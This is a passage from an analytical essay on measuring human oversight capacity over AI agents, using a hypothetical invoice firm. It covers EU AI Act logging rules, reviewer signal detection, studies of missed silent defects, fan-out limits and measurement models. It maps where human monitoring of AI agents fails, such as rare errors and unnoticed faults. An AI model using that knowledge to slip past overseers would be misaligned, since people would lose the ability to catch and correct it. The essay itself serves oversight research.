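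Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and substantial modifications, helping providers monitor their systems after release, and helping deployers (the organisations that use the systems) monitor the systems' operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

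The amendment that postponed Article 14, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postpones these duties to the same dates, in December 2027 and August 2028. It also lets the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, order the operators it supervises to keep any data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance.

Technical standards will provide the details. A draft called prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to the catalogue of ISS, the Serbian standards institute. Its current version, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN invited comments on that draft in Germany until 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

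The logging draft went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, which means national standards bodies comment and vote on it. CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so a standard published this way could have known flaws.

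After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it against the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. Providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply only once the EU's Official Journal lists it. Judging by Digital Policy Alert's dates, the quality management standard took about three months to go from adoption to listing. At the same pace, the logging standard would be listed around September 2027, three months before the first duties apply.

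The logging draft sets a fairly demanding standard for logs. It defines traceability, in the context of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. At the invoice firm, that would cover a nightly check against the bank statement that never ran. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For some harms that could be much longer than six months.

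The definition of traceability is written for authorities and providers, whose needs differ from those of a clerk with 10 minutes to stop a payment, though the draft has a separate clause on events that help deployers monitor a system. The draft also draws on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, which had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft of that standard would have logs record human interventions, retries, escalations and recovery steps. A deployment that logged these events well would collect much of the raw data for measuring latency and rollback.

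### How the proxies interact

Rollback can make up for a slow intervention. Suppose the invoice firm arranges with its bank to hold every payment for 24 hours, during which the firm can cancel it. The time available before harm rises from 10 minutes to about a day. With the latencies assumed earlier (a median of 5 minutes and a σ of 1.5), the overseers would miss the window in about 0.01% of the faults they catch, down from 32%. A hold is especially useful for actions that nobody can reverse once they take effect.

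But the hold does nothing for faults nobody catches. Of the two firms compared earlier, one caught 90% of its wrong payments and the other 18%. The hold would raise the share of faults stopped in time from 61% to 90% at the first firm, but only from 12% to 18% at the second. Herrmann therefore calls review a precondition for continuous human control.

Logs can raise the share of faults that overseers catch, but only if someone reads the logs in time. With an overnight log, 15 of the 24 hours might pass before anyone could see the fault. Logs also determine how precise a rollback can be. If the entries don't give the old account numbers, the firm can't correct just the 300 altered records and may have to restore the whole database, which wipes out legitimate work. If the firm keeps its logs in that database, restoring it could also delete the record of what the agents did.

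## The overseer's attention, skill and workload

The invoice firm's tools and logs help only if one of its six overseers notices a fault, understands it, and is willing and authorised to act. How likely that is depends on factors that a list of tools leaves out, such as how many agents a clerk is watching, how long ago the clerk last saw an error, and how well the clerk knows the suppliers.

### Noticing an error as signal detection

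Psychologists have used signal detection theory since the 1950s to measure how well people pick out rare or faint signals. In the theory's simplest form, each payment gives a reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Wrong payments tend to seem more suspicious than correct ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the theory models them as two bell curves with the same spread. The reviewer blocks a payment when it seems more suspicious than some threshold.

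*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. To calculate it, a firm needs the reviewer's hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*, which are the *d* and *f* of the earlier override-rate formula (the shares of wrong and of correct payments that the reviewer blocks):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Suppose the firm gives one clerk 200 payments to check, 100 of them wrong, and the clerk blocks 80 of the wrong ones and 10 of the good ones. Then d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A d′ of 0 would mean that the clerk blocks good and bad payments equally often. With only 100 payments of each kind, the margin of error is about ±0.4, so the test could not separate this clerk from a colleague who scored 1.9.

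The clerk can move the threshold without getting any better at telling payments apart. Here is what a d′ of 2.12 would mean in a batch of 1,000 payments, 20 of them wrong:

| Threshold | Wrong payments blocked (of 20) | Good payments blocked (of 980) | Share of blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (*F* = 1%) | 8.4 | 9.8 | 46% |
| As in the test (*F* = 10%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Lenient (*F* = 30%) | 18.9 | 294 | 6% |

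Langer and colleagues list detecting and overriding erroneous outputs among possible metrics for oversight. On that metric alone, the lenient clerk looks more than twice as good as the strict one, even though both are equally able to recognise a bad payment and the lenient one would leave 294 suppliers unpaid.

Sensitivity also differs between the two firms from earlier that each recorded 20 overrides per 1,000 payments. Reviewers at the first caught 18 of 20 errors (d′ of about 4.2), while those at the second caught 18 of 100 (d′ of about 1.9). The second firm's reviewers could still catch about 74% of the errors instead of 18% if they were willing to block 10% of good payments instead of 0.2%. Much of their trouble is reluctance to block, which a manager could probably change faster than their skill.

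### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on cluttered backgrounds, a task loosely like screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when a tool appeared in one image in ten, and 30% when it appeared in one in a hundred, a pattern known as the prevalence effect.

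In a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a stricter threshold rather than a loss of sensitivity. That is what one would expect from someone trying to keep mistakes down. If *e* is the share of payments that are wrong, the threshold with the lowest total cost is to block a payment only when the evidence favours "wrong" over "correct" by more than

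β = ((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and the resulting hit rate is Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′), where Φ is again the cumulative standard normal distribution. Take the clerk with a d′ of 2.12, and suppose that the clerk minds both kinds of mistake equally. If half the payments are wrong, β is 1 and the clerk catches 86% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, β is 49 and the clerk catches 22%. If the firm then buys better agents that err only 0.2% of the time, the clerk catches about 3%.

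The firm is still safer with the better agents, because about 2 wrong payments in every 1,000 now get through instead of about 16. But the clerk has gone from catching four errors to catching almost none, and would be little help if the agents went badly wrong. Real searchers did better than this model at low prevalence, so the figures overstate the drop in detection, though Wolfe's results also show a drop.

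The formula weights misses and false alarms by how much the clerk minds each. A wrongly blocked supplier calls the same afternoon, while a missed fraud may not surface for months, and someone else may take the blame. If the clerk minded a miss 49 times as much as a false alarm, the hit rate at 2% prevalence would return to 86%, but the clerk would also block 14% of good payments.

The effect also complicates testing. A clerk who scores well on a batch in which half the payments are wrong will probably catch a much smaller share of the errors in ordinary work, even with the same d′. A realistic test with 2% errors needs 5,000 payments to include 100 wrong ones. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to improve people's thresholds without success, but found a partial remedy in short retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback. These sessions helped people keep a good threshold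 when targets became rare again. It is uncertain how well any of this carries over from pictures to payment logs, which take more reading and reasoning.

### Experiments on people overseeing AI

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct, was visibly broken, or had a silent defect that passed the supplied checks. In one task, for example, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

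They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The record of what they did shows where the oversight broke down:

- in 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory checks;
- in 40, they tested a risk that was relevant to the task;
- in 35, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect;
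- in 30, they recognised it;
- in 26, they went on to fix it. (They fixed two more without a targeted test.)

The largest drop-off was between running any check and running one that could expose a defect. Many participants reran the example they had received or asked the agent to check its own code. They could have exposed the refund defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero, but thinking of that test requires some idea of what might be wrong.

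Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a firm that treats its overseers' hours with AI tools as evidence of capacity may be measuring the wrong experience. The type of defect mattered even more than skill. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a single hit rate for a reviewer means little without a description of the defects.

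The results by task order resemble the prevalence effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive.

Relying on passed checks is a form of automation bias called an error of omission, in which the person does not look because nothing raised an alarm. The other form, an error of commission, is following wrong advice. Gaudeul and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied advice of this kind on a much larger scale in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants used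 a system that discriminated, while others used one programmed to be fair.

Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In the terms used above, their sensitivity to this fault was close to zero, partly because the fault is nearly invisible in a single case, such as one woman's rejection, and appears only across many decisions. Someone reviewing totals would probably have had a better chance of noticing it. Motives also mattered, since participants said in interviews afterwards that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the system. With the fair system, decisions were less biased by gender but still reflected participants' own prejudices.

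Overseers can also make good output worse. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of effective oversight "synergy", in which a person corrects the AI's errors, leaves its sound work alone, and so does better than the person or the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Many of those experiments tested advice rather than oversight, so the average is weak evidence about any one deployment, but a firm still can't assume that its reviewers add accuracy.

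### How many agents one person can oversee

Even a skilled and willing reviewer can have too little time to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was a set of design workshops and did not measure how many errors participants caught.

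Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one operator can handle, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time (NT), the time a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If the operator then needs an interaction time (IT) to put it right, each robot takes up IT out of every NT + IT minutes, so that

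fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose an agent at the invoice firm can run for 66 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 2 minutes. Fan-out is then 66/2 + 1 = 34, so six overseers could handle 204 agents, just enough for the firm's 200.

This is an upper limit, and experiments suggest that the real figure is lower. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress. This consistently overestimated neglect time, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and often gave robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the user has to work out which one needs help next and recall what it was doing.

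The formula also assumes that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a machine spends waiting (WT), either in a queue or because nobody has noticed that it needs help:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. Operators' failure to notice a problem caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the software predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed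 in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

If the invoice firm's overseers take 3 minutes on average to notice that an agent needs them, fan-out falls from 34 to 66/5 + 1 = 14.2, and the six overseers can handle about 85 agents. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators' performance fell markedly once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Capping the overseers' busy time at 70% would limit them to about 143 agents even if they noticed every problem immediately.

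Fan-out may not apply to the faults that worry the board most, because it relies on performance dropping visibly when a machine needs help. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot can close in on its target at full speed while driving into a dead end. Likewise, an agent that pays a fraudster is still processing invoices at a normal rate. The firm can use fan-out to plan for agents that get stuck and ask for help, but not to estimate how many silently wrong agents its overseers can catch.

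### How much work needs review

Reviewing only the doubtful cases saves attention if the AI system can tell which of its cases are doubtful. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much difference this ability makes. They had 16 AI systems audit 750 patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers below a cut-off went to a human reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues chose the cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

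Without human review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. On 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, which would take eight hours at five minutes each. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues cite this result to argue that the capacity for oversight depends on reviewers' workload and the evidence they have.

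The exact gap should be treated with some caution, because systems that give only a few different levels of confidence have few possible cut-offs, and some therefore overshoot the target and send far more cases to review than necessary. Of two other systems that were equally accurate alone, the one with the more informative confidence needed review of 61.9% of its cases, while the other needed review of 33.9%. Chatrath and colleagues call the review share at a single target a noisy summary. Overshooting doesn't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, though, because Sonnet 5 reached a higher estimated reliability (85.6% against 82.8%) with less review.

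No human reviewed anything, which is a bigger weakness for measuring oversight. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right. Sonnet 5 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed at least 80.5%. The review share therefore measures oversight demand, and it depends on an assumption about the overseers' skill that still needs testing. The rule also leaves some errors where no reviewer would see them. Of the answers it didn't send for review, about 16% of Sonnet 5's and about 22% of GPT-5.4's were wrong.

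### What a firm can log and what it has to test

Cummings and Mitchell could measure how long problems went unnoticed because their simulator recorded when each drone needed attention. A firm usually has no such record for a silent fault, which limits what it can learn from ordinary logs.

| Quantity | From routine records | What needs a test or audit |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Agents and cases per overseer, hours on shift, length of the queue | How many more cases overseers can take before they miss errors |
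| Interaction time | Time from opening a case to sending a command | Which part of it was thought about that case |
| Waiting time | Delay after an agent asks for help | Delay when nothing asks for help |
| False-alarm rate | A good estimate, if someone checks later whether each blocked payment was sound | Little |
| Hit rate, d′ and threshold | Nothing reliable, because misses leave no mark | Cases with known answers, such as seeded faults, or an audit of approvals |
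| Review share for a target | The share now under review | The share needed, and how often reviewers are right |
| Authority | Permissions and rotas | Whether the person on duty can use them at night |
| Willingness | Very little | An unannounced drill in which stopping work has a real cost |

Time spent on each case is an imperfect substitute for a test, though it is the most tempting one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, and a clerk who knows that the firm logs review times can leave a payment open without reviewing it. Counting keystrokes would be worse. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task not typing, against 42% for those who missed it, so software that treats not typing as idleness would give the better overseers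 lower scores. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

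## Whether the proxies reflect oversight capacity or make it up

The invoice firm can now measure, among other things, the delay in its stop button, the share of payments it can recover, and the share of planted errors its clerks catch. These measures don't all relate to capacity in the same way, which complicates putting them on a common scale and averaging them. A searchable log adds to capacity by helping the clerks catch fraud, while a high catch rate in a drill is a result of capacity. Whether an indicator is a cause or an effect of capacity determines whether the firm can safely leave it out.

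### Three models

In a reflective model, the construct causes its indicators, and each indicator has its own equation:

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *δ*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is a deployment's value on indicator *i*, *ξ* (xi) is its oversight capacity, and the loading *λ*ᵢ is how much the indicator changes when capacity rises by one unit. The error term *δ*ᵢ covers everything else that moves the indicator. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) divides it into random error and whatever is specific to that indicator. For a catch rate, these would include the clerks' luck on the day and their familiarity with the kind of fraud in the drill. Personality tests rest on this model. Their designers write items that they expect to vary with a hidden trait (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

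In a causal-formative model, the indicators help to cause the construct, which now gets the letter *η* (eta):

*η* = Σ*γ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *ζ*

The coefficient *γ*ᵢ is the effect on capacity of raising indicator *i* by one unit while the others stay fixed. The disturbance *ζ* represents causes of capacity that the indicators leave out, such as a clerk's courage.

A composite is a score that someone builds by a rule:

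*C* = Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The weights *w*ᵢ are part of the score's definition and don't estimate any effect. There is no error term because the rule determines the score exactly. Kruasom (2026) points out in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that the score can still be inaccurate because its components can contain measurement error.

The word "formative" is confusing because people use it for both of the last two models. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) draws formative constructs as fully determined by their indicators, which makes them composites in the terms used here. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) keeps the two models separate, and measuring oversight requires that distinction.

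| | Reflective | Causal-formative | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram in words | Capacity → each indicator ← its own error | Indicators and unlisted causes → capacity | Indicators → score, by a rule |
| Should the indicators correlate? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Effect of dropping one | Less precision, same construct | A cause goes missing, which may bias the estimated effects of the others | A different score |
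| Meaning of the error term | Noise in each indicator | Causes of capacity that nobody listed | There is none |

The reflective equation constrains how the indicators correlate. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, two indicators correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.48. The causal-formative equation adds no such constraint, because it takes the correlations among the indicators as given.

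Dropping an indicator can do less harm to a reflective scale than to a list of causes. Suppose a reflective scale has four indicators with loadings of 0.7. Dropping any one of them lowers the reliability of their sum, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the construct, only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74. But if a firm drops rollback from a list of causes, a deployment whose payments are final will look the same as one whose bank holds payments for a day.

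Bollen and Bauldry compare the three models using a 1991 survey of 483 American adults. Three questions were about events: illness that required a doctor in the past year, a hospital stay or disability in that year, and a hospital stay or disability in the four years before it. The other two asked people to rate their health and their satisfaction with it. These two ratings correlated at 0.56, as expected if both are effects of perceived health. Hospital stays or disability in the past year correlated at −0.23 with those in the earlier years, which would be odd if both were effects of the same thing.

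They measured the mismatch between each model and the data with a chi-square statistic, which indicates a worse fit when it is large relative to its degrees of freedom:

- with all five answers as effects of perceived health, it was 61.39 on 5 degrees of freedom;
- with the events as causes and the two opinions as effects, it was 1.66 on 2;
- with the events as a composite, it was 140.09 on 1.

The composite did worst because it had no disturbance term, so the three events had to explain all of the correlation between the two opinions, even though many other things affect how healthy people feel.

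*Specifying Formative Constructs in Information Systems Research* (Petter, Straub and Rai, 2007) cites a review which found that 29% of studies in four leading marketing journals over 24 years had specified their constructs wrongly, more often by treating formative constructs as reflective than the reverse. The paper gives organisational performance, measured by productivity, profitability and market share, as an example of a formative construct. Oversight capacity resembles organisational performance more than it resembles a personality trait.

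### How to tell causes from effects

No statistical test can settle which way causation runs, so the usual method starts with thought experiments. Four questions cover most of it.

- *Which way does causation run?* Imagine changing the construct and see whether the indicator would follow, then imagine the reverse. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, use socio-economic status as an example. A change in someone's income changes their status, but a change in status need not change their income, education, occupation and residence all at once.
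- *Are the indicators interchangeable?* Someone can swap one effect for another of similar quality without changing the subject. Each cause contributes something of its own.
- *Should they move together?* Effects of one construct should. Causes may correlate positively, negatively or not at all.
- *Do they share causes and consequences?* Effects of one construct should respond to the same influences, because those influences reach them through the construct.

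Franklin and colleagues describe a stricter version of the last point, the exclusion restriction, which requires that a treatment change an effect indicator only through the construct. If therapy reduced overeating without affecting depression, it would improve the appetite item on a depression questionnaire and falsely appear to have worked. A manager who coaches clerks on the exact frauds in the next drill causes the same problem, because the catch rate rises while the clerks' ability to catch other frauds stays the same.

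The question of whether the proxies move together is the easiest to check with data and the easiest to misuse. Edwards argues that low correlations are neither necessary nor sufficient for calling measures formative, because badly designed reflective measures also correlate weakly, and formative ones can correlate strongly by chance.

There is a sharper check for four or more indicators. If all four are effects of one construct, with unrelated errors, then

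*r*₁₂*r*₃₄ = *r*₁₃*r*₂₄ = *r*₁₄*r*₂₃

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between indicators 1 and 2, because each product equals *λ*₁*λ*₂*λ*₃*λ*₄. In the health data, a test of such equalities rejected the model with five effects. Still, passing the test would show only that the data are consistent with some common cause, and it wouldn't show what that cause is.

### Logs, rollback, latency and detection

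Suppose the invoice firm replaces its overnight log with a searchable one that updates within a minute. The same six clerks can now stop frauds they would have learned of too late. If the firm instead sends the clerks on a course in payment fraud, they become better overseers, but the log still arrives the next morning. Log availability is therefore a cause of capacity. Gaube and colleagues also treat it as an input, since they list system logs among the factors that shape information availability, one of their preconditions for monitoring.

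The other questions have the same answer. A log can't replace a stop button, and a firm can keep perfect logs of emails that it can't recall once they are sent. The quality of a log depends on software and storage, which don't help a clerk know the suppliers.

Oversight capacity can also improve the logs later, because good clerks complain about bad logs and a sensible firm then buys better ones. The causal diagrams that Franklin and colleagues use can't contain loops, but they can represent this feedback if each measurement has a date. The firm should therefore record the state of its logs before it runs its drills.

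Rollback feasibility also looks formative. A 24-hour hold on payments immediately raises oversight capacity, while training clerks will not oblige another bank to return money. But rollback feasibility depends partly on the task. If the same six people moved to overseeing agents that only draft payments, the share of effects they could undo would rise sharply, even with the same skills and tools.

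This risks double counting. Chan and colleagues include the stakes of each decision in oversight demand, and irreversible actions raise the stakes, so the firm could lower its capacity score and raise its demand score because of the same actions. It could avoid this by scoring rollback only on effects that some available tool or arrangement could undo. An email that a stranger has already read would then count towards demand, while a payment that the bank could have held would count against capacity.

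Intervention latency has to be split into an input and an effect. The delay built into a stop mechanism, such as the 35 seconds OpenAI reports for its central halt, is an input. Shortening it raises capacity, but better clerks don't shorten it. The time from a planted fault to its correction in a drill is an effect, because it should fall when the log, the clerks, their authority or the mechanism improves. A firm that averages the two counts the machine delay twice, once on its own and once inside the total. Latency in real incidents is also an effect, but a noisier one, since a firm that happened to meet only obvious faults would look quick.

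The share of planted faults that overseers catch and correct is also an effect of oversight capacity. Drills are roughly interchangeable too, because the firm could replace a drill on changed bank details with one on duplicate invoices and still be testing its oversight of payments. The two drills needn't be equally hard, but deployments that do well on one should also tend to do well on the other. Some faults are much harder to catch than others, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, and a reflective model can allow for this by giving each task its own baseline.

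Several of the firm's other measurements need sorting too.

| Measurement | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours per 1,000 payments | Cause | More hours allow more checking, but a good drill result adds no hours |
| Share of shifts on which someone present may halt payments | Cause | Without permission, even a skilled clerk can't act in time |
| A clerk's d′ on a test batch | Effect of the clerk's skill, which is one cause of capacity | A skilled clerk may still lack authority or a usable log |
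| Pass rate in proof drills | Effect, mostly of the logs | The examiner picks the case, so nobody has to notice a fault |
| Override rate | Neither | It rises when the agents make more errors, even if oversight is unchanged |
| Overseers' confidence | Doubtful effect | It did not follow success across tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* |

A set of proxies can easily mix causes of oversight capacity with its effects. Among the metrics that Chan and colleagues mark as tracking capacity, the percentage of staged subversion attempts that a company's oversight systems detect is an effect. The number of researchers is a cause, and they include it because a smaller headcount could reduce capacity.

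They also say that, in general, their metrics can compensate for each other's weaknesses. This works when the metrics measure several noisy effects of the same thing, because their errors partly cancel out, but not when they measure its causes. For example, a company can't tell from even a precise count of its researchers that nobody can read the logs.

### If good firms are good at everything

A sceptic could reply that these distinctions make little difference in practice, because a well-run firm buys decent logs, tests its stop button, negotiates a hold with its bank and keeps its clerks' queues short, while a badly run firm does none of this. Across a thousand firms, every proxy would correlate with every other, and a factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables behind a set of correlations, would find one strong factor. Kruasom allows for a similar possibility with organisational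 digital capability. It could be a bundle of separate resources, or a general attribute reflected in all of them, provided that someone can defend the theory that the attribute causes the rest.

The sceptic may be right about the correlations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that empirical research is only beginning to explore how people oversee AI in real settings, so there is little evidence either way. But if the proxies do correlate because some firms are better run, their common cause is organisational quality, which is a different construct from oversight capacity.

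Confusing the two can mislead a firm. Suppose that log quality, rollback and the speed of the stop mechanism each have a loading of 0.7 on organisational quality. Each pair then correlates at 0.49. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, but that is no evidence for the model because, as Edwards notes, a one-factor model with exactly three measures is bound to fit perfectly. If a fourth proxy with the same common cause were added, the set would also pass the test of correlation products.

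Suppose a regulator makes one mediocre firm install excellent logging, which raises its logging score by two standard deviations. The firm's management is no better, but the estimate of *Q* from the three proxies rises by about 0.7 standard deviations. The firm's oversight capacity has risen because the clerks can see more, but the one-factor model has no variable for that increase.

Organisational quality is also a property of the whole firm, so the invoice agents and the recruitment tool have the same *Q* even if nobody can read the recruitment tool's logs or reverse its rejections in time.

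A measure of organisational quality might still help a regulator decide which firms to inspect first. It would be much less useful to the invoice firm's board, because it wouldn't show which part of this deployment to fix.

Analysts who assume a reflective model can also damage the measure, because they commonly delete indicators with low loadings. They would likely delete rollback, since it depends heavily on the task and on the firm's bank. The resulting scale would be more consistent but would no longer cover whether anyone could undo a mistake. Kruasom calls this "construct drift", in which statistical decisions gradually change what a measure means while its name stays the same.

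A composite would avoid the argument about causes. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* (2018) distinguishes designed concepts, which are artifacts that people make for a purpose, from abilities and attitudes, which researchers assume to exist whether or not anyone studies them. A firm's oversight arrangements are artifacts, and a regulator could reasonably define a "readiness score" for them by a rule. But oversight capacity is an ability, because whether the six clerks can stop a fraud in time doesn't depend on how the regulator defines the score. A list of arrangements will probably leave out some of the causes of that ability, which is a good reason to keep the disturbance *ζ*.

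### A MIMIC model of oversight

If some proxies are causes of capacity and others are effects, the natural choice is a MIMIC model ("multiple indicators, multiple causes"), which was also the model that fitted the health data best. It has one equation for the causes and one for each effect:

*η* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + … + *γ*₆*x*₆ + *ζ*

*y*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*η* + *ε*ⱼ

For deployments like the invoice agents, the inputs could be

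- *x*₁, the minutes until a payment appears in a searchable log;
- *x*₂, the share of reversible effects, weighted by potential harm, that the firm can undo within a day;
- *x*₃, the seconds between a halt order and the last agent stopping;
- *x*₄, reviewer hours per 1,000 payments;
- *x*₅, the reviewers' scores on a test of payment rules and supplier fraud;
- *x*₆, the share of operating hours when someone on duty may halt payments without asking.

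The coefficients on *x*₁ and *x*₃ should be negative, because longer delays reduce capacity. The effects could be

- *y*₁, the share of planted frauds that overseers correct before simulated losses reach €20,000;
- *y*₂, the share of planted duplicate invoices that they correct within a separate limit;
- *y*₃, an outside examiner's overall rating of the oversight after watching a different full exercise.

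Edwards says that the effects in such a model should describe the construct in its entirety. Each exercise should therefore require the overseers to notice, understand and correct a fault. Pressing the stop button on request would test only one input. The exercises should also take place on different days, because a day when two clerks are off sick would otherwise lower all three results together. Estimating the model requires at least two effects with unrelated errors.

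Because the inputs influence the effects only through capacity, every input must change the effects in the same ratio. Suppose that a better log raises *y*₁ by 6 percentage points and *y*₂ by 3. If extra reviewers then raise *y*₁ by 4 points, they should raise *y*₂ by 2. If they raise *y*₂ by 8 instead, the model is wrong. Bollen and Bauldry likewise treat a cause whose coefficient depends on the choice of effect as a sign of a misspecified model.

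The model could easily fail this test. A faster stop mechanism might help a lot against fraud but hardly at all against duplicate invoices, which can usually wait until morning. The firm would then have separate capacities for different kinds of fault, and a single score would hide the difference.

Kruasom warns that a variable doesn't become part of oversight capacity just because it appears on the causal side of a MIMIC model. The six inputs belong there because they fall under the definition of capacity. Organisational quality doesn't, but the model should include a measure of it as a covariate, a variable controlled for to avoid bias. If well-run firms have both better logs and more alert clerks, then without this covariate the estimated effect of the logs would include some of what the clerks achieved. The model should also control for the difficulty of the planted faults, unless every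 deployment faces the same ones.

Drills also measure capacity imperfectly. An unannounced drill comes closer to measuring the oversight that people actually achieve, which may be less than their capacity. In an announced drill, overseers may concentrate harder than they could on an ordinary day. Running both kinds would give the firm a low and a high estimate of capacity.

Each deployment supplies one row of data, so estimating the model would probably take comparable drills at hundreds of deployments. In the meantime, the invoice firm can use the classification by reporting its inputs and drill results separately. If the inputs improve for a year and the drill results don't, the firm should look for a cause missing from its list, such as clerks having learned that halting payments gets them into trouble.

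## Whether a formative construct can be estimated

Statisticians call a model *identified* when the data determine a unique value for each of its parameters. If many different sets of coefficients fitted the drill results equally well, even drills at hundreds of deployments couldn't show which set was correct. Latency, rollback and logs are of little use on their own, whether an analyst treats them as effects of oversight capacity or as causes of it.

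### Why three proxies are not enough

The perfect fit of a one-factor model with three measures, mentioned earlier, is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an analyst treats speed of intervention, rollback and log quality as three effects of capacity, and gives every variable a standard deviation of 1. The data supply three correlations, and the model has three unknown loadings. Each correlation is the product of two loadings, so

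*λ*₁ = √(*r*₁₂*r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃)

and the other two follow in the same way. Correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30 give loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and multiplying these loadings in pairs returns exactly the correlations the analyst started with. Other correlations would give other loadings and another perfect fit. The only warning the model can give is an impossible answer. Correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, would need a loading of 1.9, when no correlation can exceed 1.

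Treating the three proxies as causes of capacity makes the estimation problem worse. A causal-formative model takes the three correlations among the proxies as given, and these contain no information about how strongly each proxy affects an unobserved capacity. Any coefficients would fit the data, and adding more proxies wouldn't change that. Edwards disagrees with Bollen and Bauldry about whether such models are worth having, but they agree on what is needed to identify one.

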